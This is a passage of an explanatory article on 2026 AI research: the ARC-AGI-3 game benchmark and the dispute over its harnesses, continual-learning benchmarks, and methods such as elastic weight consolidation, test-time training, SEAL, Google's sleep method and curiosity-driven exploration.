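ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known tests of how well a system picks up new rules. In ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet released in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be that loose shapes fall to the bottom. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's technical report on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about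 20% of the puzzles by trying vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take more steps, so people need about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry in 2026 solved 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

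*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that every grid puzzle has a single correct answer and requires the solver to find the simplest rule that fits. The solver also gets all the information at the start, whereas a new employee has to find out how things work by trying them.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is closer to the employee's situation. It has 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and clicks on the grid. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

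Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows roughly how the game works, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also had software play at random for a million moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

### How people did, and how the scoring works

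To find out how people play the games, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants had 90-minute sessions and one attempt at each game. They received the same information as the AI models, and no one told them the games were a test for AI.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. Everyone who tried one of them finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished another. Added together, the figures show that people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these records. (ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the secret ones it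 uses for official scores, so people would probably do somewhat better on those.)

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level the formula is

score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that tries everything until something works scores close to zero. Later levels count more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

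In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best of about ten first-time players to the median player among those who completed the level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to match. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 30 and the new one 40. A model that took 40 actions would score 56% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

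ARC Prize also raised the maximum score on any level from 100% to 115%, so that players can make up for one poor level in an otherwise excellent game. It said the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. They would matter more to a model that played about as well as people, but none existed yet. The new baseline is still fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up on a level.

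### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model scored 0.37% when the test came out, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores rose slowly until the summer and then very fast. The table below combines figures from that article, ARC Prize's *Results* page and Faisal's coverage of the results ARC Prize published on 4 December. The table separates two kinds of harness, which ARC Prize now reports side by side.

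| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also runs a contest for open-source systems that work without an internet connection. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, but nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. The team's June entry used a fairly small open model that wrote and ran short programs as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised.

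ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games from the spring and found that the early models usually detected an action's effect on the screen but didn't turn it into a rule they could use. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan.

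The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as *Breakout*, the arcade game in which a ball knocks down bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Opus 4.7 played another game on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. It still finished the first level in 37 moves because that level was forgiving, but it kept the same assumption on the second level, where it was useless, and never recovered.

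Astra, by contrast, described each game in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where things were, what each control did and which steps remained. In an additional test where it could write programs, it wrote several for a maze game, starting with one that found routes and later adding others for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would go. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this test only shows what Astra can do when it can write and run programs.

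### What the two harnesses keep

If a harness deletes something a model with fixed weights worked out on move 10, the model has to work it out again on move 11. The dispute over Astra's score is therefore about what Astra could remember from earlier moves.

OpenAI raised the issue in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking puzzle games. It found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

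A couple of months before anyone declared the AGI era, OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

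ARC Prize had a good reason for preferring a plain harness. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on a game that was new to it. The people who built the harness had evidently done most of the learning. Chollet argues that an AGI should be able to handle a new task without special help if ordinary people can.

But he accepted that OpenAI's two settings were different. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him saying that harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge about it were not allowed, while general settings available to every customer were fair. Comparisons are less even when companies use different settings, but he thought this was acceptable if everyone reported their settings and costs clearly.

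ARC Prize has since published results for both arrangements. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, the company's own software also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The difference was enormous for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much the model thinks before each move:

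| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than on the highest setting with the Standard harness. In games it solved with both, it was also about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, it seems to have spent much of its effort working out things it had already worked out.

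In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. However, the title overstates the harness's role. Astra needed its memory to score 99.9%, as any player would, but memory alone isn't enough to work out the rules. The adapter contains no knowledge about the games, and a similar arrangement got Sol to only 38.3% on the public ones.

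For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter is the fairer choice, since nobody wiped the human testers' memories between moves. The Standard harness is more useful for a different question, whether written notes can replace memory, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks they largely can. Astra took unusually precise notes and still lost more than a third of its score when it had little else to go on. These were games that a person can finish in about 20 minutes. Notes that have to hold everything a clerk learns in six months would presumably leave out much more, though Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that models are getting better at writing them. (Whether a system can retain what it learns from one task to the next, or store it by training during use, is a separate matter.)

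ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too. That is an odd requirement for human-level intelligence, because few people would do well if they forgot all their thoughts after each move and had only their notes.

### Learning speed compared with people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need to explore much more than a person does.

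Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people was mainly about training, which does take enormous amounts of data. But after training, Astra could learn a new game from less interaction than most people needed, with its weights fixed. So a model that learns little from each experience in training can evidently learn much more from each one in context.

Astra does less well when measured by computation instead of moves. Its best run on the secret games cost $18,817. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, so at most 110 are secret and the run cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. It also calculated that powering a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent in electricity.

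Whether the number of moves or the price matters more depends on the job. An employer would pay for more thinking and fewer experiments if a wrong move could delete a customer's records, but $171 is too much for sorting out one late invoice. Prices for the same ability may well keep falling, so the number of moves is probably the more lasting result.

Even when we count moves, we aren't comparing two beginners, because Astra had been trained and most of the human testers had presumably played video games before. ARC Prize didn't select the testers for puzzle-solving ability, so the result compares Astra with ordinary adults, not people who are good at such games.

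### Whether the games were really new to the models

Laboratories may have trained their models on many similar games. ARC Prize believes that this happened with the grid puzzles, whether by accident or on purpose. The technical report for *ARC-AGI-3* explains how it could work:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and start again.

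After millions of puzzles, the secret test contains hardly anything unlike what the model has already practised.

According to the report, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta while solving a puzzle it had received only as numbers. ARC-AGI uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model had learned about ARC-AGI puzzles, but not that it had practised on millions of them.

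Practice of this kind can produce a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training and answering together took about four hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but the same method reached about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call this network generally intelligent, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 isn't enough to show general intelligence.

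ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Its designers treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The official games are secret, and AI companies have to agree not to keep data from the tests. ARC Prize acknowledges that some information may leak anyway, because the models run on the companies' computers. It compares scores on public and secret games to look for signs of leaks, but the comparison becomes less informative as both scores approach 100%.

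None of this rules out training on thousands of home-made games with similar keys, grids and levels. Laboratories don't publish lists of the games they train their models on, so outsiders can't tell how much of this training Astra had. Scores rose quickly, from 7.8% in July to near-perfect results from three companies by November, which is consistent with a real improvement in learning, a summer of heavy training on puzzle games, or both.

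A result achieved with practice would still have some value, because the model might have learned how to explore any unfamiliar system, for instance by changing one thing at a time and dropping a theory when a prediction fails. That skill would be useful in almost any job. But the model might instead have met so many game rules that it only has to recognise which ones apply, which would help it very little with an unusual invoicing system. Familiarity with other games can also be a handicap, as it was for the spring models, which repeatedly mistook the games they were given for *Breakout* and *Tetris*.

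Evidence from other kinds of task would help to separate these possibilities, but the existing evidence is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. It beat most systems built to control robots, and it can do some robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. But Astra, which learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people, scored only 29.8% on the same test. The comparison is rough because RoboDojo measures how well a model controls a robot rather than how fast it learns to, but it suggests that success in one unfamiliar setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

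### Working out a goal that nobody states

ARC Prize had said from the beginning that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra nearly got one. It regards the result as a milestone, but points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player can rely on what she saw after trying a key once. By contrast, an accounts clerk who sends a reminder and gets paid the next day doesn't know whether the reminder made the difference. She may need dozens of cases to find out, and by then the customers may have changed.

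ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test the ability to invent new ideas, according to Faisal. That may be a harder test of intelligence, but it won't necessarily be closer to learning a job.

ARC Prize also lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that its games measure, and its technical report describes this as choosing a target partly from the player's "own intrinsic drive". This description overstates how independent the ability is, because a designer wrote each game's winning condition and the player's task is to find out what that condition is. Astra inferred a goal without deciding what was worth doing, much as the new employee at the furniture maker inferred which figures her manager wanted.

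Inferring a goal from a few coloured shapes is still impressive, and only months earlier the best models could hardly do it. But the games give the player a clear signal of success by opening a new level. The employee gets no such signal, and if she gives the manager the wrong quarter's figures, he may not notice until the tax return is due.

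## Whether what a model learns can last

A player can forget everything about one ARC-AGI-3 game before starting the next without doing any worse, but a clerk who forgot everything about each week's invoices would never get better at her job. In 2026, researchers built several tests for continual learning and tried new ways of storing what a model learns in its weights.

### Telling a learner from a good beginner

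A system may score high at the end of a series of tasks only because it was good from the start. To rule this out, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses six series of tasks, each containing hidden information that a model can learn only by working through the series.

In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The columns have unhelpful names, such as "vrf" for verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. A system that learns should soon stop checking what "vrf" means. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent must also notice that some of what it learned is out of date. In another series, the agent maps radio transmitters that fall silent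 for long stretches, so a system that considers only the latest scan will miss many of them.

Each system goes through a series with its memory on, and also does every task from a fresh start. The researchers then calculate

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

Suppose a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. The gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. A stronger model that scored 0.80 with and without memory would have a gain of zero. Even an ideal learner would usually have a gain below 1, because it has to discover the hidden structure before it can use it.

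Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain over the six series, 25.4%, when it kept the whole history in its context window. The other systems had more elaborate memories. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and updates them at each turn. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and later retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after every task. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, summarise a conversation when it grows long.

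| How the system remembers | Gain with Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% |
| ACE | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That is mostly right, although Mem0 tied with plain context on gain for GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are several points wide. ACE did much worse than either and cost over three times as much to run.

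The result is evidence against the hope that a notepad can replace memory, but it doesn't show that plain context is enough. Each series has only tens of tasks, so most of the history fits in the context window, whereas six months of office work would not. With Sonnet, the notepad was also the best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, though plain context was better at picking up what was new.

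The systems also made mistakes that more storage wouldn't fix. Some reached a wrong conclusion about the database early on and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In a series about disease studies, hardly any of the systems learned anything, apparently because chance correlations misled them.

These models date from the spring. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page had the same top entry in July, and scores for newer models such as Astra don't seem to be public.

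### Five assignments in the same job

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to real employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for it, covering 89 occupations. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, an engineer at a chip company lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a processor design. She then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts one of the fixes to the old design, takes the patched design through a security review, and writes a notice for customers who own older chips. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its harness can carry notes and skills forward between assignments and between tasks.

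The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. For these results, it could resubmit failed work once after being told which category of requirement it had missed. With only one attempt per level, it passed 42.2%.

These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. To pass a level, a submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 44% of levels (0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44). An agent that fails the first level also automatically fails the other four. So a system with an excellent memory that often makes small mistakes would score badly.

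A more informative test would be whether an agent improves as it moves up the levels. Of the tasks in which Opus 5 reached a given level, it passed 86% at the first level, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates don't rise steadily, but the checklists get longer at higher levels, so the agent may have been learning while the work got harder. Separating the two effects would require a second run that clears the harness's memory before each task, which the exam's developers say they have not done.

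The harness made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

The developers also rank learning systems in five tiers. In the first, fixed rules determine what the agent keeps from its experience. In the second, the agent decides what to keep while working towards goals set by others. The third extends this to unfamiliar fields. In the fourth, the agent designs its own research into a problem it is given. In the fifth, it sets its own research goals and decides which problems matter most. The developers put Codex and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, in the first tier with signs of the second. Nobody has tested the definition of the fifth tier, and an agent could meet it while still choosing its problems to serve a purpose people gave it.

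### Where experience helps and where it doesn't

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without their memory of earlier problems, which the exam does not do. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent did every series twice, once keeping its old files and conversations and once starting fresh on each problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher with their earlier work than without it. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with their earlier work.

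Experience therefore saved time without improving the results much. An employer would still value that, just as they would value a clerk who learned to finish the same accounts by Tuesday instead of Thursday. But half an hour may have been enough for the agents without experience to reach their best result.

Practice can also make an agent more capable, at least at first. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that chose actions in a simulated home. They succeeded at about 10% of complicated chores without practice and more than 30% after practising two simple ones. Practising one simple chore helped a lot, but further practice brought no consistent gain. People usually gain less from each extra round of practice too, but they rarely stop improving after the first.

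How much an agent learns depends heavily on how somebody teaches it. In part of the test *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model tried a mathematical problem, received help, and then tried a new problem that needed the same method. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the help consisted of the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it received the answer alone. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because adapting a program is easier than inventing one. But when a manager says only "no, it should have been €4,200", a good employee can often work out how to get that figure.

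The research institute Epoch AI found even less learning in *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game that takes people two to four hours to play. It gave models the rulebook, let them play up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. Epoch AI has since tested newer models, but in September it stopped publishing charts of how they learn.

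Opus 4.8 looks much better in *EdgeBench* (2026), a test from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. There, agents interacted with 134 realistic tasks for up to 12 hours, and their average scores followed a smooth curve:

score after *t* hours = *S* ÷ (1 + (*m* ÷ *t*)ᵇ)

*S* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *m* is the time it takes to reach half of *S*, and *b* determines how abruptly the score rises. For Opus 4.8, *S* is 55%, *m* is 0.8 hours and *b* is 0.93. The formula gives a score of about 28% after 48 minutes and 51% after 12 hours.

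Both results can be true. An agent that stays with one task for hours can probably keep correcting the same work, whereas each new card game presents a different situation and gives little evidence of which decision went wrong. A job involves both kinds of improvement, but employees get better from year to year by applying what they learned in one situation to the next.

### Why new training can erase old skills

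The systems in these tests kept their weights fixed. Updating the weights is one way to make learning last, but training a network on something new can destroy what it learned earlier. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many weeks late an invoice will be. It adds one weight, *w*₁, if the order is large, and another, *w*₂, if the customer is abroad. It first trains on large domestic orders, which are two weeks late, and ends up with *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0. Then it trains only on large foreign orders, which are four weeks late. Its first prediction is two weeks too low. Because the prediction is the sum of both weights, training raises them equally, to *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1. The model is now right about large foreign orders, but it predicts that large domestic orders will be three weeks late when they are still two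 weeks late.

A well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare it to attaching a spring to each weight that pulls it back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to the old task. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes it, training minimises

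error on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × sum of *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of all the springs together. *F*ᵢ measures how sensitive the old predictions were to that weight.

In the invoice example, *F* is 1 for *w*₁ and 0 for *w*₂, because *w*₂ made no difference to domestic orders. Only *w*₁ has a spring, so training now settles at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 2, which is right for both kinds of customer and doesn't stretch the spring.

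In real networks, most weights take part in many skills, so after enough tasks there may be few left that can move freely. The springs also resist updates whether they reflect a mistake or a real change. If domestic customers did start paying three weeks late, the spring on *w*₁ would make that harder for the model to learn.

Mixing old examples into the new training also works, and in this example it again leads to 2 and 2. But retraining a large model on everything it once learned whenever a customer's habits change would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change only a few weights or add new ones.

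### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training lets a small part of the network, called the "fast weights", learn from the text it is processing while the rest of the network stays fixed. For each token, the network computes a key, which works like a label, and a value to store under that label. As *Select-TTT* (2026) describes it, an ordinary training step then adjusts the fast weights to reduce the error in predicting the value from the key.

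Suppose a model has a single fast weight, starting at 0, and stores the value 6 under the key 2. Its prediction is 0 × 2 = 0. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the value, its slope is (0 − 6) × 2 = −12, and a step size of 0.25 raises the weight to 3. Looking up 2 then gives 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct. But if the model next stores the value 1 under the key 1, the weight falls to 2.5, and looking up 2 gives 5. One fast weight can't hold two facts properly, but thousands of them can hold many facts if the keys are different enough.

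*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that updating the whole network this way would take a lot of computation in a large model and be hard to spread across many processors. *Select-TTT* points out that even fast weights often need special layers and compute-heavy pretraining from scratch, and that updating them after every token is slow because each update can't start until the previous one finishes.

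The bigger limitation is that the learning usually doesn't last. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes fast weights as belonging to one input sequence. They are a compact way to remember a long document, and the next document normally starts with a new set. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts learning during use as continual only if it persists and changes the system's later behavior. Most test-time training doesn't meet that standard, although a company could in principle keep a customer's fast weights from one day to the next.

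A related method does somewhat better at keeping old context. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a model that pauses when its context reaches a set length, goes over the material several times to refine its fast weights, and then clears the original text. In artificial tests, more passes helped the model recall and reason about the cleared text. This could help a model work through a very long day, but nobody has shown that the fast weights would still be useful months later.

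### Models that write their own lessons

Training a model on a new document often teaches it little. In SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model reads a passage and writes its own training text from it, called a self-edit. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and is then tested on the passage's content without seeing the passage. If its score improves, the self-edit receives a reward, and further training makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

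*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on questions about passages the models could no longer see. Before any training on a passage, a model answered 31.9% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.4%, while SEAL raised it to 46.7%.

However, a model using SEAL gradually gets worse at earlier material as it makes more self-edits. The method is also slow. Judging a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so trying ten for each of 100 passages would take between 8 and 12½ hours. Someone also has to provide suitable test questions for every passage.

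### Google's sleep method

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, also want to solve the forgetting. They build on *Nested Learning* (2025), an approach in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds. Its attention layers take in every new token and lose it when the conversation ends, while its other layers never change after training. Nested Learning adds blocks that update at speeds in between. One might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so that the fast blocks hold recent details and the slow ones hold more lasting knowledge.

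In this example, the fast block updates ten times for each update of the slow one, and could overwrite something important before the slow block has absorbed it. The sleep method moves the knowledge across first:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of new weights in the slower block and freezes the old ones.
3. It trains only the new weights, until the model with the update answers much as it did before the update.
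4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights, which frees them for new material.
5. The model then "dreams". It writes practice texts about what it recently learned, mixing in unrelated knowledge at random. Copies train on the most promising texts, and texts that improve a copy's results earn a reward, as in SEAL.

With the full method, a model correctly answered 48.9% of the questions about a single passage, slightly more than with SEAL. After training on 200 passages in one run, it answered 46.2%, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. Without the dreaming, it answered only 35.7% of the questions about a single passage, so most of the improvement on this test came from the model's own practice texts, and the transfer between blocks added a little.

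The transfer matters more when a model learns things in sequence. The study's models learned to translate from two languages that were not in their pretraining data, Manchu from China and Kalamang from Indonesia. A model that learned both in its context, one after the other, lost most of its gains. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model can keep one new skill while acquiring another.

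Learning two languages is still far short of learning throughout a career. The main experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. Some of the tests were very small, including one with eight puzzles, on which the method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. Each sleep also uses up new weights in the slower block, and the experiments don't show how well this would work after several hundred sleeps.

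### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used no training. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a way to run programs, but blocked every tool that could calculate gradients or run an optimiser, so the model itself had to choose which weights to change.

The model started from its own marked answers to mathematics problems. Many had failed because it ran out of space before finishing, and in one it had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model wrote code to inspect its weights and the signals passing through its layers, made a change, and compared the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Separate software then tested the edit on 256 problems that the model couldn't see, after which the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

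In the best of eight sessions, the model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% after it adjusted one setting in 48 layers. By its own account, this made those layers lose earlier information faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which would be enough to explain the whole gain. Another session reached 61.3%, a third reached 57.8%, which could be due to chance, and the model withdrew in the other five.

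This result is remarkable, but the model mostly corrected a bad habit rather than learning a new fact or skill, and people had told it which kind of failure to reduce. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that damaged them, so the method may work better in larger models.

The sessions didn't build on one another either. Each began from the original weights, and they differed only in a random number. Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell, because each submitted edit was better than the one it replaced. But three different results will come out in rising order one time in six by chance. For continual improvement, the edited model would have to start the next session and improve again, which the researchers leave for later work.

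The model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. After the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in the copy, the copy solved none of 200 new problems. The undamaged model found the right table and limited its extreme values without seeing the original values. The copy then solved 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

### What products use, and what a clerk does differently

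Products mostly use the simpler methods. Claude Code, Codex and Claude Cowork keep files, skills or summaries in a harness and don't change the model's weights. Cursor is an exception, since it updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data pooled from all its users. No company appears to have announced a general assistant that uses SEAL, Google's sleep method or self-editing to learn each customer's business. One obstacle is that the company would have to store and safety-test a different version of the model for every customer.

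A more basic obstacle is that methods that store lessons in the weights usually need someone to mark the model's work. SEAL and the dreaming stage of Google's method need test questions, and the self-editing model needed problems with known answers. At the furniture maker, nobody writes test questions about which customers pay late. The clerk has to notice for herself that a reminder sent on a Friday gets no reply, suspect that this is worth remembering, and check over the following weeks. Language models can judge some of their own work, and the survey describes a method, TTRL, that creates rewards from a model's own attempts at problems without supplied answers. But a model that marks its own work may reinforce its mistakes, especially in an office where only the manager knows the right answer.

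She is also good at dropping beliefs that are no longer true. If a customer that always paid late is bought by a larger firm and begins to pay on time, she will probably stop chasing it after a month or two, while still remembering how to deal with the others. A notes file can hold both facts, but the agent has to realise that the old note is wrong. The agents that stuck with their first guesses about the database had access to the correction but didn't use it. Storing those guesses in the weights would only have made them harder to remove.

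## How a machine can be built to set its own goals

The clerk gives herself something to learn when she suspects that reminders sent on a Friday get no reply and starts keeping track. In most of the methods described so far, people chose what the model would practise. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have tried to build machines that make this choice themselves, using built-in rewards known as intrinsic motivation. It is hard to write a reward that leads the machine to something worth learning.

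### Novelty, surprise and the noisy television

The simplest idea is to reward novelty. Suppose that each time a cleaning robot visits a room, it earns 1 point divided by the number of times it has been there. The first visit earns 1 point and the tenth only 0.1, so the robot keeps looking for new rooms. Real surroundings almost never repeat exactly, so many programs instead estimate how much a situation differs from the most similar ones they have stored. But new things are not always informative. The robot could keep earning points by repeatedly spilling a box of screws, since they land differently each time.

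Another idea is to reward prediction error. The agent predicts what it will see after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake. This draws it to whatever it doesn't yet understand, and as it learns, the reward there shrinks and it moves on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no other reward learned to play many Atari games and got past more than 11 levels of a Mario game. The study suggests that this works partly because designers lay out games to guide players, so a curious player tends to make progress.

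Some things stay unpredictable however long one watches them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which would hold a curiosity-driven agent's attention indefinitely. The best-known example is a television that changes channels at random. In the 2018 study, adding one to a maze drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal if the experiment ran long enough.

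A small test world in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows the size of the temptation. In half of its 900 squares, every visit shows the agent 200 fresh coin flips, coded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each flip, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error is

√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

Practice cannot reduce this error. In the other half, the patterns can be learned, so the error can fall towards zero. An agent that seeks out errors therefore ends up getting the most reward where it has nothing to learn.

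### Learning progress

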